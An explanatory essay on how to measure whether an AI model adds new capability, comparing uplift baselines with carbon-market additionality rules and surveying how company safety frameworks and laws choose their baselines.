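# Counterfactual Baselines for Claims of New AI Capability

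## What a claim of new capability compares

A counterfactual baseline for an AI model is what the same actor could have achieved at the same task, on the same date, without that model. A claim that a model can do something new compares the model with this baseline, which includes what people could already do with their own skill, ordinary software, the internet and the AI models they already had. Announcements often leave the baseline out. The model's marginal capability is the difference between what people can do with it and what they could do without it. A company's decisions about whether to release a model, who can use it and which safeguards to build first can all depend on the size of that difference. The problem predates AI. In carbon markets, an emission cut is called additional if it would not have happened without the credit that paid for it.

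### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this definition, under which the set of frontier models changes as the field advances. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as reproduced by the legal archive AGORA, instead defines a frontier model as a broad, adaptable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a model keeps the label even after other models surpass it.

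A public model is one that outsiders can use, either through a paid service or by downloading its weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. The distinction matters for baselines because a company can change or retire a paid service but can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

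A model's results also depend on the effort put into getting them. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, splits up its work and checks the results. Elicitation is the broader effort to get a model's best performance, through prompts, scaffolds, extra training and repeated attempts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that lists these techniques and ties the effort to the resources of the people the developer worries about. The assessors gave that passage 75% and wanted more detail on those resources. Elicitation affects both sides of a comparison. If a developer spends a month tuning its new model and an afternoon on the old one, part of the measured gap comes from the extra tuning.

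Uplift is the improvement in people's performance that access to a model causes, but organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, which describes models rather than people's performance. The paper prefers "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes that the effect is positive.

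### When a claim becomes testable

Almost no result could refute the claim that "the model can repair faults in unfamiliar software". One success in a thousand tries would make it true in a sense, and after a hundred failures, a defender could still reply that the testers had prompted the model badly.

A claim of new capability becomes testable once it names the task, the actor, the actor's other resources, the budget and the date. For example, it could specify that on 1 December 2026, people with a technical degree, a laptop and internet access get one working day and one submission to repair a fault in a program they have never seen. A repair succeeds if the program then passes a set of hidden tests. Changing any of these conditions can change the result. A second submission raises everyone's success rate, and a later date gives the actor access to better public models.

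*Principles and Guidelines* provides a template sentence for the same purpose, with slots for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the comparison condition, and the study period. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes further than the study behind it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly argues that researchers can't usefully define uplift until they write down a risk model, such as a low-skill lone actor with few resources, and that they should base the measurement on that model.

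Some company policies already specify several parts of this comparison. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which safeguards a model needs, tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the outcome could not be achieved with existing tools at the same scale, by the same kind of actor or for the same cost. It gives 2021 as an example of a date for those tools. This is a pre-AI baseline as defined in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A post-AI baseline would include the models already available.

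### The formula and its unobserved term

With the task, actor, budget and date held fixed:

**Marginal capability = P(success with baseline resources plus the new model) − P(success with baseline resources alone)**

P is a probability, in practice the share of attempts that succeed.

Only one of these terms can be observed for any one person. Suppose an engineer repairs a fault on Tuesday with the new model's help. Nobody can observe what she would have done that Tuesday without it. Having her repeat the job unaided on Wednesday would not show this, because she would already know where the fault is. Testing her beforehand on a different fault changes both the task and the date.

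Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. They then subtract the success rate without the model from the success rate with it. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that people use "baseline" loosely for both this kind of control group and an earlier measurement of the same participants, which cannot replace a control group.

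Subtracting the success rate without the model from the rate with it gives the model's average effect but does not show who benefited. If 20% of people succeed without the model and 60% succeed with it, the share who succeed only with the model is between 40% and 60%. It is 40% if everyone who would succeed alone also succeeds with the model, and 60% if all of those people fail with it.

The comparison is easier when a model works by itself, because a tester can reset a public model and run it on the same task as many times as the budget allows. This is why reruns with public models matter so much in the dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

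Marginal capability is also narrower than marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as how much releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Risk depends on how many people try and how much harm each success causes. A ten-percentage-point gain in the success rate means one extra success if ten people try and a hundred if a thousand do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore first estimates each step of a harmful scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert advice, and then works out what the models add.

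### One set of results, several answers

Suppose a test of the software task above produces these results. Novices succeed 20% of the time with the internet alone, 50% with the best public model and 60% with the new model. Skilled specialists with the internet alone succeed 70% of the time.

| The new model in a novice's hands (60%), compared with | Baseline | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
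| a novice with the internet alone | 20% | +40 points | 3.0 |
| a novice with the best public model | 50% | +10 points | 1.2 |
| a specialist with the internet alone | 70% | −10 points | 0.86 |

A developer could truthfully announce that the new model triples novices' success rate, and a critic could truthfully reply that the public model already provided 30 of those 40 points. The comparison with the specialist is useful, but it does not measure marginal capability as defined above, because the actor has changed. The figures also leave out how specialists perform with the new model. If it raises their success rate from 70% to 95%, that may be the most important result, and a test on novices would miss it.

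The ratios in the table follow a measure that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends for dangerous tasks, which is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. The paper's unaided group may search the web but may not use AI, so the ratio here would be 3.0, and the public model's 50% would not enter the calculation. Ratios and differences can also rank results in opposite orders. A rise from 1% to 5% is a larger ratio than the novices' rise from 20% to 60% (five compared with three), but a smaller gain (four percentage points compared with forty).

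When the unaided success rate is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. A small sample can produce a zero by chance, since ten novices who each have a one-in-ten chance of success will all fail about a third of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for a third condition in which the AI works alone. If the new model scores 60% by itself, the novice has merely passed on its answer.

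The comparison also depends on the budget for attempts. If everyone gets three independent tries and can tell when they have succeeded, novices reach 49% with the internet, 88% with the public model and 94% with the new one. The new model's lead over the public model shrinks from ten points to six, while its lead over the internet grows from 40 points to 45. These figures overstate how well novices would do with the weaker tools, because real attempts are rarely independent and someone who misunderstands a fault once will tend to misunderstand it again.

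The novices' results do not apply to other users either. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that working with an AI raised people's performance by 16 to 24 percentage points over working alone. The gains were largest for the least able users and on the hardest items, and a single overall figure would hide most of these differences. AI help also narrowed the gap between the best and worst users by 59%.

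### Four senses of "new"

"Is this new?" has at least four meanings, and different decisions rest on them.

A claim of new capability can mean that no earlier model did the task. In the example, the new model is the first to meet the developer's threshold for "can do" if that threshold is 55%, but not if it is 45%. Forecasts mainly use this sense because they need a series of models tested in similar conditions. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) describes a typical case. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025, and the company began planning as though each new model could reach the "High" cyber level in its framework. The trend is a reason to prepare, but it is not evidence of what skilled people or other companies' models could already do on the same exercise.

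A much stronger claim is that no person did it before. The example does not support this claim, because specialists succeed more often than novices with the new model. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" level for threats with "no ready precedent", such as helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel biological threat. At that level, it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. Without waiting for proof, the company tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. One way to cross the Critical cyber threshold, however, is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Human experts already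 find such flaws, so part of what would be new is the scale and the lack of human help.

"New" may also mean cheaper or faster, which success rates alone can't show. Suppose an attempt costs $300 with the public model, $420 with the new one and $1,400 with a specialist, including wages. Dividing by the success rates gives $600, $700 and $2,000 per successful repair. The new model is then far cheaper than the specialist but somewhat more expensive than the public model, even though it succeeds more often. Whether a model needs safeguards can also depend on cost or speed. OpenAI's High cyber threshold covers a model that removes the bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, and the company must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing such a model outside the company.

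Finally, less skilled people may now be able to do what only specialists could. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is of this kind, since it requires meaningful help, relative to the tools of 2021, that enables novices to create known threats. Restricting access makes the most sense for this kind of change. If a developer gives only vetted specialists access to the model in the earlier example, it serves people who mostly succeed anyway and excludes those whose success rate the model would triple. The same restriction does much less about a capability that no person had before, because specialists may be the people able to use it.

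Release decisions can draw on any of these senses, and the choice of baseline may determine the outcome. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's rule that a model reaches its critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If the example's task were dangerous, Meta could point to the 50% that novices reach with a public model and conclude that the new model falls short of the threshold. OpenAI, measuring from 2021, would have to count the full 40 points. The paper found that at least six of the thirteen companies and institutes with published safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Such comparisons could let a company relax its safeguards after a rival's release. California's law is stricter on one point. It excludes from catastrophic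 risk any information that people can already get in similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not itself a foundation model, the law's term for a broad, general-purpose model, so the same answer from a rival's chatbot does not count.

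## How carbon markets test whether a reduction is additional

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A company that buys one usually sets it against a tonne of its own emissions. The credit offsets those emissions only if the project needed the money from selling credits. If a developer would have built a wind farm without that money, the wind farm's credits don't make up for the company's emissions.

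Issuing carbon credits requires judging whether a project is additional and how many tonnes of emissions it saves. The saving is roughly the emissions in the baseline scenario minus the project's own. A wind farm that needed the credit money can still receive too many credits, known as over-crediting, if its developer overstates how much coal the local grid would have burned without it. Assessing a claim about an AI model likewise requires judging whether the model made a difference and how large that difference was.

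### The additionality tool

The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) is a widely used procedure for the first judgement. Governments created the mechanism under the Kyoto Protocol so that projects in developing countries could earn credits and sell them to richer countries. The tool dates from 2004, and Verra's draft *Additionality Assessment* builds on the 2012 version. Verra is a non-profit that runs a registry of voluntary credits.

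The tool's first step is optional. If a developer shows that a project is the first of its kind, the project counts as additional and the developer can skip the remaining steps. The equivalent claim for AI, that no earlier model has done the task, would be a poor shortcut because specialists may have done the task for years.

Every other developer starts by listing the realistic ways to supply the same thing, such as the same amount of electricity as a wind farm. The list must include the project itself without carbon credits and, where it applies, carrying on as before. Which alternatives are realistic depends on the investor. A coal plant may be an alternative for a public utility but not for an independent company investing in wind. The developer must remove illegal alternatives unless it can show that the authorities systematically fail to enforce the law and that people widely ignore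 it.

For an AI claim, the alternatives are the other models and tools the same actor could use, along with doing the work without AI. The rule about unenforced laws carries over well. If a provider's terms forbid some use of a public model but people routinely get around the ban, the model still counts as an alternative.

The investment analysis then tests whether the project would have made financial sense without credits. If credits are the only income, the developer just has to show that at least one alternative costs less. Otherwise, the developer compares the project's return with the returns on the alternatives or with a benchmark, such as government bond rates plus a risk premium.

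Suppose a wind farm costs $100 million to build and runs for 20 years. It earns $11 million a year by selling 250,000 megawatt-hours at $44 each, and spends $2 million of that on running costs. Its internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the future income exactly repays the building cost, is 6.4%. If investors in that country expect 8% from such projects, the farm is not worth building. But if each megawatt-hour displaces 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide and credits sell for $10 a tonne, the farm earns another $2 million a year and its return rises above 8%.

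| The invented wind farm | Net income per year | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast, no credits | $9.0 million | 6.4% |
| Electricity price 10% higher, no credits | $10.1 million | 7.9% |
| Construction 10% cheaper, no credits | $9.0 million | 7.8% |
| Both changes together, no credits | $10.1 million | 9.3% |
| As forecast, with credits | $11.0 million | 9.1% |

The middle rows are a sensitivity analysis, which the tool requires for the two comparisons of returns. The farm's return stays below 8% after either change alone but not after both, so the verdict depends on whether both changes together are realistic. It also depends on the price forecast, which the developer supplies. If the forecast had been $49 per megawatt-hour instead of $44, the farm would have been viable without credits. The tool limits the developer's discretion by requiring inputs that are standard for the market,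 the same assumptions for the project and its alternatives unless the developer can justify a difference, and a result that a reader can reproduce.

The AI counterpart is the cost of succeeding with tools people already have. In the software example above, a successful repair cost $600 with the public model, $700 with the new one and $2,000 with a specialist. Suppose a repair is worth $1,000 to the program's owner. If the specialist were the only alternative, the owner would leave the fault unrepaired without the new model, so the new model would make the difference. With the public model available, the owner would have paid for the repair even without the new one. A sensitivity analysis would vary the price of each model, the number of attempts and the effort put into elicitation. The rule about equal assumptions would require comparable effort on both models.

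A developer can use barrier analysis instead of the investment test or alongside it, so a project that fails the investment test can still qualify by showing a barrier. The barrier might be a lack of trained workers, missing infrastructure or an unusually high risk that the technology will fail. It must be serious enough to stop the project but leave at least one alternative open, and the credits must help to overcome it. Anecdotes can support the case but aren't enough on their own.

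In AI, the barriers are skill, cost and access. The most useful part of the carbon market test to borrow is the requirement that credits help overcome the barrier. Suppose novices fail to repair a program because they can't get into the private server where it runs. A model that explains the fault better does not remove that barrier, even if its explanations impress the testers. An uplift claim should name the step where people get stuck without the model and show that they get past it with the model.

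The last step is to check whether similar projects are already common practice. If other companies have built comparable wind farms in the same country without credits, a developer who claims to need credits must explain why its project is different. For example, the earlier wind farms may have received a subsidy that has since ended. Without an essential difference of that kind, the project is not additional, even if the developer's financial analysis shows that it needs the credits.

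For AI, common practice is what specialists already do. If security teams regularly find a kind of fault by hand, a developer whose model finds one has to point to a real difference, perhaps in price or in the number of programs the model can cover. This check works well against claims that rest on a weak comparison group, because the evidence comes from outside the developer's own test.

When developers check whether a technology is common practice, they leave other credited projects out of the count, so if every wind farm in a country sells credits, wind power never becomes common practice there. The Clean Development Mechanism excludes those farms because they may have needed the money too. A pre-AI baseline similarly leaves out earlier AI models, so the measured gain can stay large even when the newest model adds almost nothing to what they could already do.

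### What the Paris Agreement changed

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement set up a successor to the Clean Development Mechanism, and a Supervisory Body under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) writes the new mechanism's rules. This section describes the additionality rules in version 2.0 of UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, in force since 21 May 2026, and the baseline rules in version 1.0 of UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, which took effect in May 2025. The body approved new versions of both in October 2026, according to UNFCCC's *23rd meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2026).

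To count as additional, a project must now cut emissions by more than the law requires, avoid locking in polluting technology for decades, and be one that would not have happened without the mechanism. The lock-in requirement has no obvious counterpart in a claim about what a model can do. The default test for the third requirement is investment analysis, which must be paired with a common-practice check.

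The new rules restrict the barrier route mainly to projects in individual households, such as more efficient cookstoves, and to small organisations that can't normally borrow. Anyone else has to justify using it. Anecdotal evidence no longer counts. A project being the first of its kind is now only one barrier that a developer may cite, and the developer must still show that it would have stopped the project. Barriers with a monetary cost, such as high interest rates, go into the investment analysis.

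That last change would clarify many arguments about AI and skill. A novice who can hire a specialist for $1,400 faces a cost, while one who can't hire a specialist at any price, perhaps because none would agree to the job, faces a barrier. The two cases need different evidence, and a cheaper model affects them differently.

Another rule requires developers who do their own investment analysis to use figures that match what they showed their managers, investors and lenders when the project began. A developer can't promise the bank a healthy return and then tell the regulator that the project would lose money. AI companies could follow the same rule, so that a company couldn't tell investors its model has a unique capability and then tell a regulator that public models already have it.

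The UNFCCC additionality standard also allows an alternative to case-by-case analysis. Whoever proposes a crediting method may show that a whole class of projects passes a test, for example because they use a technology with a small market share in a certain region. Projects that meet the conditions for the class, called a positive list, then pass automatically. The proposer must say how long the method stays valid, and the standard gives three years as an example. An AI version would be a published list of tasks that no public model can do, and a model that did one of them would count as having a new capability without further argument. Three years would be far too long for such a list, because a single model release could make an entry wrong.

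The other way to test additionality is a performance threshold. A project qualifies if it beats others on some indicator, such as emissions per unit of electricity. This test can be used only for standardised products, and only if better performers have been shown to be more likely to be additional. The threshold has to be strict enough that a project passing it is at least 90% likely to be additional. AI developers often treat a high benchmark score as a sign of new capability without evidence that the two are linked. They would have to show that earlier models with similar benchmark leads let people do things they could not do before.

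Wind farms still have to go through the main tests. UNFCCC's *Electricity generation from renewable sources connected to an electricity system*, in force since 30 July 2026, covers new wind farms and includes investment and common-practice analysis. UNFCCC's *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026) records that the body adopted this method and at the same time asked its experts to review the common-practice thresholds, which remain a matter of judgement.

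### Setting the size of the baseline

Once a project counts as additional, someone has to set the emissions level against which it earns credits. The UNFCCC baseline standard offers three ways to set it.

Two of them are performance standards. The first sets the baseline at the emissions rate of the best available technology, meaning the cleanest option that people in the area can buy and that typically pays for itself. The second sets it at the average rate of the best performers, which can include at most the cleanest 20% of comparable output. Suppose ten equally large cement plants emit between 0.60 and 0.90 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, and the cleanest two emit 0.60 and 0.64. The second standard would set the baseline at 0.62, so a new plant at 0.70 would earn no credits, even though it may well be cleaner than most of its rivals.

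In AI, the equivalent is to compare a new model with the best public model for the task, or with the average of the best few. Beating the average public model shows little, because people with a hard task can choose a better one. The condition that the technology be affordable also applies, so if the best public model costs more per attempt than the actor can pay, it does not belong in that actor's baseline.

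The third route bases the baseline on the site's actual or historical emissions. The standard reserves it for cases with little data on similar activities, and it suits sites that differ greatly from one another. However, past emissions may not have continued. A factory with a 30-year-old boiler would have replaced it at some point, so the old boiler can serve as the baseline only for as long as it would have kept working. An AI company has a similar problem when it compares a new model with last year's published scores. Last year's models achieved those scores with last year's scaffolds, and people may get more out of the same models today.

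Matched controls deal with this problem by measuring what happens elsewhere while the project runs. Verra's *Improved Forest Management Using Dynamic Matched Baselines from National Forest Inventories* (2025), known as VM0045, does this for forests whose owners cut less timber or manage the trees differently. For each sample plot in the project, the developer uses a government forest survey to find similar plots outside the project. A matching procedure weights these plots so that their average resembles the project plot at the start. The weights then stay fixed, with rare exceptions, while surveyors remeasure every control plot at least once a decade.

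In an invented example, a project plot holds 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare in its trees. Three control plots hold 96, 104 and 104 tonnes, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, so their weighted average is also 100. Ten years later the project plot holds 118 tonnes and the controls hold 106, 110 and 94. The third control lost carbon because its owner felled some trees. The controls' weighted average is now 104.8. A before-and-after comparison would credit the project with all 18 tonnes that its plot gained. Subtracting the 4.8 tonnes that similar forest gained without the project leaves 13.2 tonnes per hectare, before deductions for uncertainty and for logging that moved elsewhere.

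Fixing the weights at the start prevents developers from choosing again after ten years and dropping the comparison plots that grew well. Matching is still imperfect, because owners who join a carbon project may differ from their neighbours in ways that no forest survey records, such as having already decided to stop logging.

The AI counterpart is a set of public models rerun on the same tasks and the same date as the new model. The testers choose the models, scaffolds and budgets before they see any results. This gives better evidence than matched forest plots, which are always different pieces of land, because every model can attempt exactly the same task. Some cases in both fields have no usable control. According to a statement that the American Forest Foundation reproduces, Verra accepts that the matched-plot approach does not suit projects where a control group does not exist or is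 too hard to determine. Even for forests, the method has been limited to the United States, although cCarbon's *Verra expands VM0045 improved forest management methodology beyond United States* (2026) describes a consultation on using other countries' surveys.

Carbon market rules also limit developers' freedom to choose their own baselines. Under VM0045, developers must use the data sources and matching variables that Verra has approved for their country. The Article 6.4 rules go further. The Supervisory Body can set a best-available-technology baseline itself, or a host country can propose a standard baseline for a whole sector, which can be mandatory. The UNFCCC standard encourages this because developers who choose their own baselines may select ones that overstate emissions. For AI, a public institute could publish the scores of public models on a fixed set of tasks. A company would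 then supply only its own model's score, so it could not exaggerate its lead by running the older models badly.

### Lowering the baseline over time

Article 6.4 rules also lower baselines, so that projects earn fewer credits than a neutral estimate would give them. The amount depends on how the baseline is set. For a historical baseline, the reduction applies from the first year and is at least 10% of the gap between baseline and project emissions, or more if the estimate is very uncertain.

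Suppose a factory has been emitting 100,000 tonnes a year and a project will cut that to 40,000. The baseline must be below 100,000 by at least 10% of the 60,000-tonne gap, so it can be at most 94,000. If the lower end of the 95% uncertainty range is 8% below the central estimate, the baseline drops to 92,000, because the lower figure applies. Each later year, the baseline falls by at least 1% of the first year's baseline emissions, or roughly 1,000 tonnes. By the sixth year it is about 87,000 tonnes, and the factory earns about 47,000 credits instead of 60,000.

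The initial cut does not apply to baselines built on the best technology or the best performers, because they are already demanding. These baselines normally fall by the same minimum each year afterwards, though the Supervisory Body can grant exemptions, for instance where the yearly cut would leave a project with no credits. Every project's baseline must also stay below a cautious estimate of business as usual. Developers recalculate that estimate for every year of the project and use it as the baseline if it is lower than the planned one.

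The discount for uncertainty could also be applied to AI claims. If a public model succeeds in 50% of test runs but the sample is small enough that the true rate could be 58%, a company claiming an advance would measure its lead from 58%. The yearly 1% adjustment is harder to apply. Cement plants and power grids change slowly enough for a schedule, but public models can go from failing a task to doing it reliably in one release, so an AI baseline needs a date and a new measurement.

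### Where the analogy breaks

Carbon regulators rely on financial forecasts because they can't rerun twenty years of a country's electricity supply without one wind farm. AI testers can usually rerun a public model, and when they can, the result should count for more than any argument about what the model could plausibly have done. The financial and common-practice tests are still useful for questions a rerun doesn't answer, such as whether anyone would have paid for the work.

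Carbon markets also have a common unit, which AI capabilities lack. One tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage as another, so a registry can add up credits from thousands of projects, and some of the random errors will cancel out. Gains in repairing software and in designing a chemical process can't be added up this way. A model that adds nothing on nine tasks and a great deal on the tenth may be the one that matters most, and an average over all ten would hide that gain.

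The most awkward difference between carbon markets and AI is in developers' incentives. A carbon developer profits from a higher emissions baseline, so "conservative" in regulators' rules always means fewer credits. An AI company may want a weak baseline when it advertises a model and a strong one when it argues that the model needs no extra safeguards. For the novices in the earlier example, the conservative figure for an advertisement is the 10-point gain over the best public model. For a decision about safeguards, it is the 40-point gain over the internet alone, because underestimating what the model adds is the worse mistake there. A rule that tells companies to choose the conservative baseline must therefore also specify which decision the baseline is for.

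## Choosing the baseline and its date

Developers compare new models with five main baselines: a fixed date before modern AI, their own previous model, the best public model, the best open-weight model and a competitor's model. The table below extends the software example to all five, with invented figures for the baselines missing from the original example. Only vetted customers can use the competitor's model in this example.

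| Baseline | Novices' success | New model's lead | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone (pre-AI) | 20% | +40 points | How much has AI as a whole changed what novices can do? |
| Best open-weight model | 40% | +20 points | What does the new model add to tools that nobody can withdraw? |
| Developer's previous model | 45% | +15 points | What has changed since the developer's last release? |
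| Best public model | 50% | +10 points | What can novices do now that they couldn't do the day before? |
| Competitor's restricted model | 55% | +5 points | How far ahead of its rival is the developer? |

For most people, a new model's marginal capability is its lead over the best public model. A rival's restricted model belongs in the baseline for a vetted security firm, but not for a novice who can't get access to it.

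Safeguards complicate the comparison when a task is dangerous. If the public model refuses most requests for help, novices may succeed only 25% of the time with it, which makes 25% their baseline. Refusals matter much less in an open-weight model, because people can train them away. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend judging such a model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it after further training. The same standard should apply when an open-weight model is the baseline. Retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, but a professional team can do it once and publish the result for everyone else.

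A baseline that includes AI models can change within weeks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) lists results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and no earlier model on the list had completed it. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, completed it in two of ten. Mythos Preview's lead over the next best model on the list therefore fell from 60 percentage points to 40 in sixteen days. Both rates are rough, since a model that succeeds twice in ten attempts could have a true success rate from 3% to 56%.

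A pre-AI baseline can mean the tools of 2021 or today's tools without AI, and the two differ because websites, databases and ordinary software have improved since 2021. If novices would have succeeded 15% of the time with the internet of 2021 and 20% of the time with today's internet without AI, then five points of the gain since 2021 did not come from AI. Nobody can run a trial on the internet of 2021, so researchers have to use today's.

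### What companies have written

In an October 2025 survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and colleagues identified six companies that refer to competitors' models. The table below covers these companies and draws on that survey, the comparison by Anterola and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). All six belong to the Forum, an industry body.

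| Company and version | Baseline for judging danger | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools of 2021 for biology, researchers' 2024 baseline for AI self-improvement, none for cyber | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival's comparable model has weaker ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For cyber, a world without generative AI | Google may relax security if similar public models have weaker security |
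| Anthropic, May 2025 | The state of the world in 2023 | Anthropic may relax safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Part of the threshold itself |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information | The baseline includes open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear |

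OpenAI's "net new" test uses a baseline of "existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)" without frontier AI. "Existing" suggests today's tools, and 2021 is only an example, so the only firm requirement is that the baseline exclude frontier AI. OpenAI uses separate thresholds, some with their own dates, to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

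Meta also uses the phrase "net new", but the Frontier Model Forum reports that Meta counts other frontier models among the existing tools. OpenAI and Meta therefore use the same phrase for opposite baselines, even though OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one source of its criteria.

Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario fails when two models could each enable it alone. If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can say the scenario would occur without its own model. Neither model then reaches the critical threshold, although the scenario was impossible a week earlier. Courts have dealt with similar cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet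 some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

Anthropic has changed its position several times. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. From October 2024 its policy also covered a rival that was merely "on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds, so the baseline could include a model that did not exist yet. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the cyberattack category, for which Anthropic had never settled on a threshold. Version 3.2, from April 2026, has a threshold for AI research that compares the pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Anthropic has to estimate that expected pace because nobody can observe it.

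OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. The framework's wording may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it.

### What the law requires

California excludes information that people can get from sources other than foundation models, which sets a baseline unlike any of the companies' own. The baseline has no fixed date, since a web page published tomorrow would count. It may also be hard to enforce, because if someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, a company could argue that the information is now available from a source other than a model. The exclusion covers only information, so it matters little for a model that can carry out an attack by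 itself.

Beyond that exclusion, the law mostly lets companies choose the baseline. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the state has no penalty for missing a standard shared by all companies. A company that sets a lenient baseline therefore takes less legal risk than one that sets a strict baseline and misses it.

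Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code distinguishes safety measures, such as refusals, from security measures, such as protecting the weights from theft. Williams and colleagues read the Code as letting a company take open-weight models into account when choosing security measures. This is reasonable, because guarding a model's weights achieves little if thieves can download an equivalent model for free. The researchers found it less clear whether a company may also use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures.

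In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The case for including existing models

The main argument for a post-AI baseline is that a release decision should depend on what the release would change. If anyone can already download a model that succeeds at a dangerous task half the time, withholding another model that does equally well protects almost nobody and denies it to everyone with a legitimate use for it. Comparison with a pre-AI baseline doesn't show whether a model is redundant in this way or doubles the danger.

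The Frontier Model Forum warns that a standard fixed in, say, 2023 could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also warns that companies may be unable to keep to such a standard without industry-wide rules. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good statistics.

Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, apply the idea to open-weight models. They recommend the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for releases that exceed the best closed models. Releases that match the closed models would go through standard tests, and those well below them would need only light checks, so the most effort would go to releases that add the most to what is already available.

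Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. European transport regulators, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. That rule sets a minimum level of safety, whereas a comparison with a careless competitor can lower the level required. Williams and colleagues doubt that any airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival's passengers had died.

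### How small steps add up

Suppose novices have a 6% chance of completing a dangerous task without AI. Twelve models come out over a year, and each raises the chance by two points. Companies add safeguards only if a model raises the chance at least five points above what it is with the best public model. None of the twelve does, so companies release them all without extra safeguards, and the novices' chance reaches 30%. If a thousand people try, the number who succeed rises from 60 to 300.

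Suppose also that four companies take turns releasing the models, so each company's previous model is always four releases old.

| Release | Success rate | Gain over best public model | Gain over company's previous model | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8% | – | – | +2 points |
| 3rd | 12% | +2 points | – | +6 points |
| 5th | 16% | +2 points | +8 points | +10 points |
| 12th | 30% | +2 points | +8 points | +24 points |

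The third release crosses the five-point threshold if the baseline is no AI, and every company's second release crosses it if the baseline is that company's previous model. But if a single company made all twelve releases, each would gain only two points over its previous model. A company can therefore stay under a threshold measured against its own previous model by releasing smaller improvements more often.

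A two-point gain is also hard to detect. A randomised trial would need about 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 14% success rate from a 16% one. Distinguishing 6% from 30% would take only about 40 in each group. If a company tests each of the twelve steps only against the one before, with a few hundred people, each test will probably show no significant effect.

Publishing both baselines exposes the problem, because a reader of the twelfth company report would see a gain of two points over the best public model next to a gain of 24 points over no AI. The gain over no AI would not be enough by itself, because every model after the second crosses the threshold on that measure, including any that add nothing to what is already public.

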